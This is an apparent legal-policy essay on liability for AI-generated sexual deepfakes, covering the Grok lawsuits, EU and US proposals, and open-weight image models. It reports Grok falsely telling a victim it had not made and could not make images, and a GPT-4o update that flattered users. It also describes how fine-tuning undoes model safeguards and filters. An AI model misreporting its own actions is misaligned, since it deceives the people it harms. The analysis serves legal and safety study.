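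American law has a stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities. A contractor that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage, however careful it was. The *Restatement* limits this rule to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner refused to apply it to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He thought negligence was enough because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. He saw strict liability as useful when care can't reduce the risk enough and the remaining option is to move the activity or do less of it. This is close to Shavell's distinction between care and activity level.

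A hosted generator fails almost every part of the test. Image editing is common, the harm isn't physical, and filters prevent much of it. There would also have been no harm if the boy had behaved reasonably. Courts have declined to apply the rule to gun makers because the danger comes from firing guns, not making them. A nudification service is closer, since the harm comes from the service it exists to provide, but it would still not meet the requirement of physical harm. Legislatures can drop that requirement, as Minnesota has in effect done with HF 1606.

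### What Grok did

This account comes mostly from the plaintiffs' complaints. xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and promised it would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots reject. In August 2025 it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. Eleven days earlier, a senior employee had posted that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When a reporter asked Grok Imagine for pictures of Taylor Swift without requesting nudity, it produced topless videos.

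On 24 December 2025, xAI let every user of X, Musk's social network, tag Grok in a post and have it edit an image. Previously, only paying users could do this. Grok published the results as public replies, often beneath the original photograph. On 31 December, Musk asked it for a picture of himself in a bikini, and requests for such pictures of other people then became popular. Users who could not get full nudity asked for transparent bikinis or bikinis made of dental floss.

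The complaints cite two estimates of the scale. The *New York Times* counted more than 4.4 million images over nine days and judged that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that about 3 million of 4.6 million images were sexualised and that 23,000 appeared to show children. Its sexualised total is higher partly because it included men and children and covered a slightly longer period. Neither figure measures NCII specifically. Baldocchi cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes the trend began with adult performers asking Grok for sexual pictures of themselves, so some of the people shown had presumably consented.

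On 8 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs saw this as starting to charge for the abuse.

### Ashley St. Clair's suit

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, brought the first product claim when she sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok made pictures of her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in explicit poses. According to Baldocchi's summary of her complaint, Grok replied that it would stop when she asked, but then generated many more images, and X cut off her account's income.

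If she can prove this, it would help her show that a safer design was available. xAI could have given Grok a list of people who had objected, and blocked sexual edits to pictures of anyone on it. The list would be cheap, but it would protect people only after they had discovered the first picture.

So far the parties have argued mostly about where to hold the case. xAI moved it to federal court in New York and sued St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she had broken X's terms of service by suing elsewhere. The New York judge denied her request for immediate relief and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). He later ordered the transfer. By July St. Clair had asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and the judge had refused to delay the transfer in the meantime (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't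 Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its suit, which St. Clair has called "jurisdictional bullying", proceed (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

### The January class action

A woman from South Carolina filed the first class action eight days after St. Clair. She had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it to X several times a day. X at first refused to remove it, then took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She also complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the picture and could not make pictures at all. She lost about five hours of unpaid work, and losses this small are why such cases usually need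 a class action.

Her complaint gives the most detailed account of a safer design. Many of the precautions are also on the Tennessee plaintiffs' list, but she adds two that are specific to Grok on X. She says Grok should not have posted altered pictures publicly and should have been able to delete them when the person shown objected. Both precautions would have reduced the harm even if every filter had failed, without stopping users from editing pictures in private.

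She also relies on Grok's instructions, which xAI wrote and published. Under them, the model had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless another rule imposed one. A separate safety instruction prohibited CSAM, but, according to the complaint, none prohibited sexual deepfakes of adults. The instructions are unusually good evidence of a design choice, since a plaintiff would normally need discovery to find anything like them. xAI could have added a sentence prohibiting such deepfakes with almost no effort. It is less certain how much that would have helped, because users can often get around a model's instructions.

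KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case now has four plaintiffs. One is a man who posted a shirtless photograph. Another is a woman who learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving CSAM. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. None of those pictures appeared on X, and nobody alleges that she uses X.

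That matters to the dispute over where the case belongs, because a company can't easily hold a bystander to a contract she never made. xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to send the case to Texas because X's terms require users to sue there. It argued that the other three had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms and kept using their accounts. xAI also asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. In late September 2026 Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

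### The March class action for minors

None of the three Tennessee plaintiffs encountered Grok on X. In December 2025, one of them received an anonymous Instagram message warning her that somebody she knew had shared sexual pictures of her and other girls on Discord, a chat service. She recognised the photographs used to make them, including one from her school's homecoming and another from her yearbook. She could tell the pictures were fake only because she knew the scenes had never happened.

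According to the complaint, the man who made the pictures used another company's app, which sent his requests to Grok. The plaintiffs say that xAI sells other companies access to its model but runs it on its own servers, partly because handing over the model would let others copy it. They will have to prove that the app ran on Grok. If it did, xAI may say that it supplied only a component and that the app's maker was responsible for safety. The plaintiffs would have a good answer, because xAI would have received each photograph on its own servers and could have refused it.

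The plaintiffs propose a ban on all sexual content as the safer design, and say xAI's large competitors had adopted one. If a jury agrees that nothing less would protect children, xAI will have to defend the value of adult content in general, which is a harder question than the value of undressing strangers. Even if xAI wins that argument, it could still lose the case because it could have adopted the narrower rule against sexualising uploaded photographs.

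Two pieces of evidence bear on the balance of risk and utility. In instructions published in November 2025, xAI told Grok to assume good intent and said that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was under age. In August 2025, Musk defended the spicy mode by referring to the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. The plaintiffs read this as a reference to the claim that pornography helped VHS win. If they are right, the mode's main benefit was commercial advantage over rivals, and a jury is unlikely to give that advantage much weight against harm to children.

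In August 2026 another proposed class action added the allegation that xAI had trained Grok further on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs can prove this, xAI was making Grok's design worse as people used it.

### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that they are the first American states to sue over Grok's sexual images. Both accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety and of promoting its "spicy" mode without proper guardrails. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that xAI and X had repeatedly told consumers they were safe from abuse.

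In a claim over misleading statements, the states can argue that the company's assurances were false without settling the hardest questions in a product claim, which are whether Grok is a product and whether emotional harm is enough. But such a claim depends on the company having made promises. It would be harder to bring against a nudification service that promises nothing, though states can often sue over unfair practices as well as deceptive ones.

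| Suit | Safer design | Main claims | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair, January 2026 | None reported, though her facts suggest blocking edits of people who object | Defects in design, manufacture and marketing, negligence, unjust enrichment (MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026)) | No emergency order; transfer to Texas |
| Class action, January 2026 | Filters, no public posting, deletion on request | Strict liability for design and manufacture, negligence, nuisance, appropriation of likeness, defamation | Plaintiffs can stay anonymous; no pause and no transfer |
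| Class action for minors, March 2026 | No sexual content at all | Strict and negligent design defect, federal CSAM and trafficking claims, nuisance | None reported |
| Virginia and Oregon, November 2026 | Guardrails on the spicy mode | Misleading consumers, promotion without safeguards | None reported |

The reported rulings are all procedural and have not yet decided whether Grok is a product, whether its design was defective, or whether any product claim will survive a motion to dismiss. xAI may also try to rely on Section 230, but that defence is harder to make when the company's own model made the pictures and posted them from its own account.

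### A shield for companies that comply

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that courts treat a generator's design as defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people quickly, anonymously and without leaving a trace. A company could avoid this by making its output traceable to the user, through a watermark combined with registered accounts or a record of internet addresses. It should also keep identifiable people out of sexual images, for instance by accepting only text prompts, not uploaded photographs, for such images. These duties would apply only in dangerous contexts, so users could still make other images, such as an armchair shaped like an avocado, anonymously.

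Their article is not quite clear about whether a company needs both precautions. At one point it says that sexual output should be traceable, or should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". The difference matters because traceability alone would do little for the girl in the invented case, who may well learn that the boy made the picture and still be unable to collect damages from him. The article predicts that traceability will deter people even without a lawsuit. The Grok episode suggests this effect can be weak, because users made enormous numbers of requests in public posts under their own account names. Many of those accounts were pseudonymous, though, so a link to a legal name might have deterred more people.

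Keeping real people out of sexual images addresses the harm directly. Limiting the tool to text prompts would have stopped the boy, who needed to upload a photograph. It would not protect celebrities whose faces the model can generate without a photograph, so a company would also need to filter names.

A company that adopts the safeguards would not be liable even if a picture still got through and hurt somebody, so the victim would bear that harm. This exemption makes the proposal a negligence rule in nearly everything but name. The proposal calls the women and girls foreseeable victims of "negligent behavior" and would hold a company liable when it did not "reasonably implement" the safeguards.

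It does differ from ordinary negligence because the list of precautions exists in advance. Companies would know what to do, and victims would not have to hire experts to argue about it. But the outcome depends on what the list requires. In the running example, suppose traceability alone costs 0.5 and reduces the harm only from 10 to 9. If the list requires nothing else, the company complies, makes 3.5 and leaves victims with 9 of harm. If the list requires the heavy safeguards, the company would lose 2 by complying, so it withdraws the tool. Unless somebody keeps updating the list, the company also has no reason to develop better filters.

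The paper proposes letting victims claim the company's profits instead of compensation, a remedy called disgorgement, which is useful when distress is hard to value in money. It offers two measures of those profits. The narrow measure takes only what the company saved by leaving out the safeguards. In the example this is 2, which reduces the profit from 4 to 2. The company would make the same 2 with the moderate safeguards, so it gains nothing by leaving them out, but any chance of escaping a suit would make leaving them out more profitable. The broad measure takes all the profit from the unsafe product. The company would then install the safeguards as long as it thought it more likely than not that it would have to pay.

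The broad measure could be far out of proportion for a tool like Grok, which earns most of its money from harmless uses. It suits a nudification service much better, because all of that service's profits come from the wrong. California's statute on the use of a person's likeness already lets a plaintiff recover profits attributable to that use. The Tennessee plaintiffs also ask for xAI's revenue under California's unfair competition law, but that request may fail. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can use that law only to get back money or property in which they have an interest, and the girls never paid xAI anything.

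### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and let victims bring a federal claim against developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill counts emotional distress as a harm, which would remove the obstacle that worries Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers. That would have spared ClothOff's victim months of trouble if the company had complied, but a service that hides its owners would probably ignore the requirement.

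The bill would not make design liability much stricter than it is today. A court would still have to decide whether the developer should have chosen a safer design, and a developer that had chosen one would usually win.

### The European directive

The European Union has already adopted a replacement for its 1985 product liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the replacement, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges are supposed to consider what the public at large can expect, so the girl's expectations count as well as the boy's.

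The directive is narrower on injury, covering damage to psychological health only if it is medically recognised. According to its preamble, an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A girl with diagnosed depression could claim under the directive, but one who was humiliated without becoming ill would need to rely on other national laws.

Its rules on evidence would help her considerably. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. The judge must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The AI Act's new ban on systems without reasonable measures against sexual deepfakes may well be such a rule. If so, a company that breached it would have to prove that its product was not defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively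 difficult for her to prove a defect, causation or both, the judge can also presume them once she shows they are likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the boy's part in the harm would not lower what the company owes her. The company could try to recover some of the money from him. The directive's rule is better for her than California's rule on damages for distress.

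The directive will not help the people whose pictures Grok altered in January 2026, because it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December. Courts will have to decide how that cutoff applies to a hosted model that was already available and that its owner keeps updating.

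## Open-weight releases: liability after control ends

xAI can change what Grok does for every user at once, because the model runs on its own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability. In the invented case, the girl's picture came from weights the company had released, combined with an adapter and an app that it knew nothing about. A court that wants to judge the company has to look mainly at what it did before anyone downloaded the file.

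### What a developer loses at the download

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why a hosted provider's controls stop being reliable once people have their own copies of the model. The developer no longer sees what users ask for. It can publish a filter with the weights, but the filter is separate software that anyone running the model can switch off.

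The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues note, OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the repository Hugging Face.

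Stability AI used LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion captioned images from the web, to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 a researcher reported that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material, and the group behind it published a cleaned version the following August. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of these models are still in common use.

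After release, a developer can still take down its own copy, publish a safer successor and report harmful derivatives to the repositories that host them. These steps reduce the number of new copies but leave the old ones working. American product law sometimes requires a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers later, but a warning would not have stopped the boy.

### Precautions before release

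Most of the useful precautions therefore come before release, and they differ in how much protection remains afterwards.

| Precaution | What the developer does | What remains after download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes CSAM, and perhaps all sexual images, before training | A model that lacks the ability until someone teaches it |
| Suppression, or "unlearning" | Retrains the finished model so that it stops producing nudity | The same, but usually easier to reverse |
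| Testing | Checks what the model can do, including after modification | Only what the developer learned |
| Staged access | Offers a hosted version first and watches how people misuse it | Only what the developer learned |
| Licence terms | Forbids sexual images of real people | A legal claim against users it can rarely identify |
| Separate filter | Checks prompts or finished pictures | Protection only where users leave it on |

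Kamachee and colleagues looked for these precautions in the published documents of ten popular open-weight video models. None of the developers reported suppressing sexual content, releasing in stages or testing what their models could do after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Only one document mentioned filtering sexual images from the training data, in a single sentence. Five of the ten licences prohibited NCII, so the cheapest precaution also seems to be the most common. But the team read only English documents, and just one developer replied to its questions, so some companies may have done more than they reported.

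Two launches in 2022 show how much difference precautions can make. OpenAI filtered sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, had outsiders test the model and kept it on its own servers. Users have generated some sexual content with it, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII at scale. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a trial period and a filter that users could turn off. It reported no tests for sexual images, and modified versions of the model became standard tools for making NCII. Hosting alone doesn't explain the difference, since Grok was also hosted.

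### How long safeguards last

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning. The practical aim is to make this difficult enough that fewer people do it.

The effects of filtering training data seem to last longest, though the best evidence comes from text models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models treated after training. Models may relearn nudity more easily than biology. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works well for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and researchers don't yet know which of these nudity resembles.

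Suppression after training is weaker. The Singapore document reports that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. For image models, Kamachee and colleagues cite a method by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content and still let the model learn harmless images. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed such protections with fewer than 100 training examples.

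Many users would never try to remove a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they often lack the skill or the incentive. A schoolboy with a phone usually lacks the skill, but he doesn't need it if someone else has already removed the safeguards and uploaded the result. How much a safeguard delays him therefore depends partly on whether repositories and app stores take down the modified versions.

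The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the 1.x models on largely unfiltered web images, filtered out adult content for version 2.0 in November 2022, and appears to have resumed training on it with SDXL in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted each version's derivatives on Civitai.

| Base model | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per 100 others | Other derivatives, calculated from the ratio |
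|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | about 28,000 |

Judging by the last column, the fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the effect of filtering. People also made about 80 times fewer non-sexual derivatives of 2.x than of 1.x, so most of the fall reflects a model that few people wanted for any purpose. The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Users complained about the missing nudity, but also that the model was poor at celebrities and artists. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half.

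Filtering doesn't always work even this well. Alibaba says it filtered the training data of its video model Wan, yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 66.5% of the nudified videos on 4chan to Wan. Alibaba has published almost nothing about how it filtered, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering was poor or other people's fine-tuning undid it.

A newer idea would protect particular photographs. Some existing tools make faint changes to a picture that interfere with attempts to edit it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes building support for those tools into the released weights, so that the model would resist editing a protected picture. The protection would have to survive changes to the weights, which is also the hard part for every other safeguard. It would help the girl only if she had treated her photographs before the boy copied them.

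### From the picture back to the model

If the girl sues the company behind the base model, she has to show that the app ran on that model, that the model contributed to the picture, and that reasonable care before release would probably have prevented it.

The app's operator knows which files it used, so its records would be the best evidence of the model's identity. If the claimant can't get them, she may be able to identify the model from the adapter. An adapter has to fit the layers of its base model, so the file usually shows which family the base model belongs to, and repositories often list the base model that the uploader declared.

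Technical tests can add to this, but each proves something narrow. If the developer added a watermark and nobody has removed it, it can show which model made a picture, but not which adapter or app was used. Mai and colleagues point out that a watermarked picture on a seized device can also help to show that the device's owner created the picture rather than downloaded it.

Fingerprinting compares two models to see whether one descends from the other. This would help her if the operator had renamed or altered the company's model. Researchers found early methods unreliable and easy to evade, and Mai and colleagues describe the newer ones as nascent.

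A membership test estimates whether a model's training data included a particular image. These tests rarely achieve the low error rates a court would want, but they do better on small adapters trained on a few pictures. They could help a woman whose ex-boyfriend trained an adapter on her photographs, but not the girl, because the adapter used in her case works on pictures of anyone and its author had never seen her.

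Error rates matter more when searching many adapters than when checking one already under suspicion. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent adapters can usefully support a case against a suspected one, but running it on 35,000 adapters would flag about 350 innocent ones.

Statistics can't easily replace this evidence. The 4chan study attributes 42.4% of nudified images to the Stable Diffusion family, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard a civil plaintiff must meet. In *Sindell v. Abbott* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A court would probably not extend that rule to image models, because some produce nudity much more readily than others, whereas every manufacturer's pills carried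 the same risk.

Even if she identifies the model, the company will say that the adapter caused the harm. Whether that is right depends on what each file contributed. If the base model could already produce realistic nudity and the adapter only made the result more reliable, the company's choice of training data clearly contributed to the harm. If the company had filtered its data and the adapter's author taught the model nudity from scratch, the company contributed only a general ability to draw people, and she would struggle to name a precaution it had failed to take.

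The hardest case is the middle one, where the company didn't filter but the adapter's author was determined enough to have added nudity anyway. The company would argue that filtering would have changed nothing. The plaintiff could reply that the Civitai counts suggest people build fewer such tools on a filtered model. The company might then say the author could have chosen another company's unfiltered model, but courts would probably reject that excuse for the same reason as with hosted generators.

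### The claims against Stability AI

A pending lawsuit raises most of these problems. In July 2026 the plaintiffs in the class action against xAI on behalf of minors added Stability AI as a defendant. They also added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, whose claims concern Grok. The claims against Stability AI come from the three original plaintiffs in Tennessee. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new allegation that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

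The report doesn't identify a version of Stable Diffusion, and the original complaint alleged that the same man's app sent his requests to Grok. An app can use several models, so both allegations may be true, but the plaintiffs will have to show which model made which pictures.

CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing it had trained the model on CSAM. The plaintiffs also say the company added stronger safeguards in version 2.0, then removed them because users disliked them. Their lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose not to for the sake of profit.

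It will be difficult for the plaintiffs to prove that the company knew about the CSAM in LAION-5B. Researchers reported it in December 2023, 16 months after the first release and five months after SDXL, so the plaintiffs would need internal documents showing that the company knew earlier. It would be easier to show that the company should have checked, because it trained on billions of images from the open web. The plaintiffs don't need to recover illegal images from the model itself, which is rarely possible. Mai and colleagues cite a study that extracted only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training images.

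The allegation about removing safeguards is stronger. A plaintiff in a design case normally has to persuade a jury that a safer design was feasible, and here the company had already released one. The rule against using later safety improvements as evidence would not protect the company, because version 2.0 came out years before these plaintiffs were harmed. The company could answer that few people wanted version 2.0, so the safer design drove away far more than a few users looking for pornography. The plaintiffs can say that the company abandoned a working safeguard if the app used SDXL, but not if it used 2.x.

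The plaintiffs accuse both companies of negligence, defective design, public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. Negligence and defective design fit Stability AI best, because they concern its choices before release. The claim of producing CSAM fits it poorly, because it never received the photographs or ran the model. The federal trafficking law can apply to a business that should have known it was profiting from a trafficking venture, but only if the business took part in the venture, and Stability AI offered its model to everyone.

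Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the suit proposes a separate nationwide class against Stability AI. It would cover people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with apps built on the company's models. Every member would have to trace a picture to one of those models, which may make the class hard to manage. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has implemented robust safeguards. There are no reported rulings on the claims against it.

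### What open release is worth

Courts and legislators also have to consider what the public would lose if developers stopped releasing weights. The evidence of a loss is strongest for research. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese text model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art system. Much of the work on suppressing nudity, identifying abusive adapters and testing watermarks also requires access to weights.

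Defenders of open release also argue that it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, which is plausible but very hard to measure. The Civitai counts are at least some evidence that artists and hobbyists use these models. Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL together have roughly 100,000 derivatives without a sexual tag, nearly twice the number with one. Some of the 100,000 copy real people's faces, and a count of files does not measure their value.

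In deciding liability, the total value of open release matters less than the value a precaution would remove. Researchers can study a filtered model, and most artists can use one. Filtering mainly hurts adults who want to make lawful sexual images, but it also hurts everyone else if it makes the model worse at drawing people. It seems to have had that effect in Stable Diffusion 2.0, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

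### Charging whoever removed the safeguards

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues briefly suggest several ways to apply their proposal to open releases. One is to exempt the original developer when somebody else removes its safeguards, and to hold that person liable.

Some American product law supports this. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker's hand was injured in a moulding machine after the factory cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible, because the factory had substantially altered the machine and destroyed a safety feature. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a jury consider whether a forklift was defective because its maker had designed the overhead guard to come off. A filter that anyone can turn off is more like the removable guard, while suppression that takes days of retraining to undo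 is more like the gate.

German criminal law allocates liability in a similar way, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026). Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed hypothetical cases in which someone uses an image model to make CSAM, then resolved their differences. They concluded that the user is the main offender and that the individual responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence. If a third party modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further from the crime.

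The German offence requires intent rather than carelessness, but a developer who foresees the crime and accepts that it may happen has the required intent. Under the analysis, missing or outdated safeguards may be evidence of that acceptance, and a developer with state-of-the-art safeguards is unlikely to be guilty. No German court has confirmed this reading, and it covers only CSAM.

Holding only the modifier liable may leave victims uncompensated, because modifiers are often pseudonymous hobbyists with no money. Exempting the developer would also give it no reason to choose safeguards that are hard to remove. Defenders of the exemption can reply that it would cover only developers who had installed reasonable safeguards, which answers the second objection if courts count durability as part of reasonableness. The girl would still get no compensation unless the last modifier is a business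 she can find, such as the app's operator.

### A licence as sufficient care

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also suggest that a company could satisfy its duty of care by releasing its model under a licence that prohibits removing the safeguards. The company would not be liable if users broke the licence. This rule would be easy to administer, and even a student could comply with it.

A developer can rarely enforce a licence against people who ignore it. Kamachee and colleagues found two sections prohibiting NCII in Stable Video Diffusion's licence, yet it was one of the models people used disproportionately for sexual videos.

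A licence can create some friction, meaning small obstacles that put off casual users, because it gives a developer grounds to demand that a repository remove a derivative. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues emphasise friction, but most of what they describe comes from safeguards and the skill needed to remove them. A legislature could preserve the licence's benefit by shielding from liability only developers who enforce their licences, for instance by searching the main repositories and reporting violations.

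Mojica-Hanke and colleagues find that a ban in the terms of use is no defence in German criminal law and may even help to prove that the provider foresaw and accepted the risk. A ban does show foresight, but it seems weak evidence of acceptance, since the provider has at least stated an objection. If courts treated bans as incriminating, developers would have a reason to leave them out.

### Dividing liability by added capability

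Mai and colleagues mention a proposal that liability for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether the fine-tuning introduced a harmful capability that the base model lacked. A more ambitious version would divide the damages according to how much capability each party added.

The split of damages between the company that released the base model and the author of an adapter depends heavily on the method used. Suppose the base model alone turns a photograph into a convincing nude in 10% of attempts, and the adapter raises this to 80%. If a court starts with the base model, the company contributed 10 of the 80 points and the adapter's author 70. On damages of $500,000, the company would owe $62,500. But the adapter does nothing without a base model, so a court that started with the adapter would attribute all 80 points to the company. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages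 the two orders. It gives the company 45 points, or about $281,000.

Measuring success rates would face the same legal obstacles as testing hosted generators. The method also leaves out the app's operator, who added no technical capability but gave the boy access to the tool. One answer is to measure what each party added for the actual user. The boy could not have run the two files himself, so by that measure the app added nearly everything.

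The original proposal avoids most of this because it depends on a yes-or-no question, whether the base model could already make such images. If it could, its developer remains a defendant; if not, the main defendant is the person who added the capability. A jury can then divide the damages by fault, as juries already do, without claiming to measure anyone's contribution precisely.

### Judging the decision to release

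Under negligence, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have released this model with these safeguards. Similarly, Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The quoted wording doesn't settle whether a safeguard counts as "in place" if someone else later removed it.

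A safeguard can be reasonable even if anyone can undo it, though a developer may argue otherwise. In the running example, moderate safeguards cost 2 and prevent 7 of harm on a hosted tool. If only a share *d* of that protection survives release, they prevent 7*d*, which exceeds their cost when *d* is above 2/7, or about 29%. If half survives, the harm is 6.5 instead of 10, and the release is worth 4.5 to society instead of 3. If only a fifth survives, the safeguards aren't worth installing, and the court has to ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

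Shavell doubted that courts could judge how much of an activity people should do. A release is easier to judge than a year of driving, because it is a single decision that usually leaves a record of meetings and test results. In the example, a court would still allow the release, because the benefits of 13 exceed the harm even without safeguards.

Some developers argue instead that a safer release achieves nothing while unsafe models remain available. Kamachee and colleagues compare the situation to online piracy, where determined users can always find a free copy. Even so, they cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. Piracy is a distant analogy, but many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, who seem likely to be put off by small obstacles.

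The better objection is that small developers may stop publishing models if they fear that a jury will judge them in hindsight. A university group, for example, can't easily run a hosted trial for six months or pay outsiders to test its model. A court can take account of this under negligence, because the burden of a precaution is part of the test and an obscure research model exposes fewer people to harm. But a small group can't predict what a jury will decide, so a short list of required precautions would suit it better than a general standard.

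Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a downloadable model needs safeguards that are state of the art when the user downloads it. On that view, a developer that still offers a 2022 model on its own page in 2026 can't rely on the safeguards that were normal in 2022. A court hearing a negligence claim could adopt the same approach, since the developer can still take down its own copy at almost no cost.

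### Strict liability for the releaser

Shavell's distinction between care and activity level also supports a stricter rule. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can take no more care, and some harm will follow whatever precautions it took before. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have to consider it when deciding whether to release the model. It would also have a reason to develop more durable safeguards, as in Shavell's example of safety research.

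But the case for sparing general tools is even stronger for open-weight releases than for hosted tools. In the example, if half the protection survives, the company earns 4, spends 2 on safeguards and pays 6.5 in damages, so it loses 4.5 even though the release is worth 4.5 to society. Identifiable companies would probably stop releasing weights, leaving only developers that no court can reach.

A supporter of strict liability could propose limiting it to companies that release models trained on unfiltered sexual images. Companies could avoid this liability by filtering their training data or keeping the model on their own servers, and researchers would still have open models to study. Wan shows the weakness of this compromise, because a company can report that it filtered its data and still release a model that people use widely for abuse. Someone would have to decide how much filtering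 is enough, which is the same question a court would face under negligence.

### The European exclusion for free software

The EU's new product liability directive exempts some releasers because it doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, and putting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as placing it on the market. If a business builds the free software into its own product, a victim can claim against the business for defects in that software, but not against the original author.

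A student who publishes a model as a hobby is clearly outside the directive. The company in the invented case is probably covered, because it sells business licences and a hosted version of the same model. Under the preamble, supplying software is commercial if it is done for a price or in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, and they may lose the exemption if they use those details for marketing, or perhaps even to track who has the model.

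The meaning of "free and open-source" is also uncertain for models. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, copy, change and redistribute it. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data or training code. A licence that prohibits sexual images of real people also restricts how people may run the model, so a strict court could decide that the model isn't free software. The developer would then lose the exemption because of a clause that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would accept as sufficient care.

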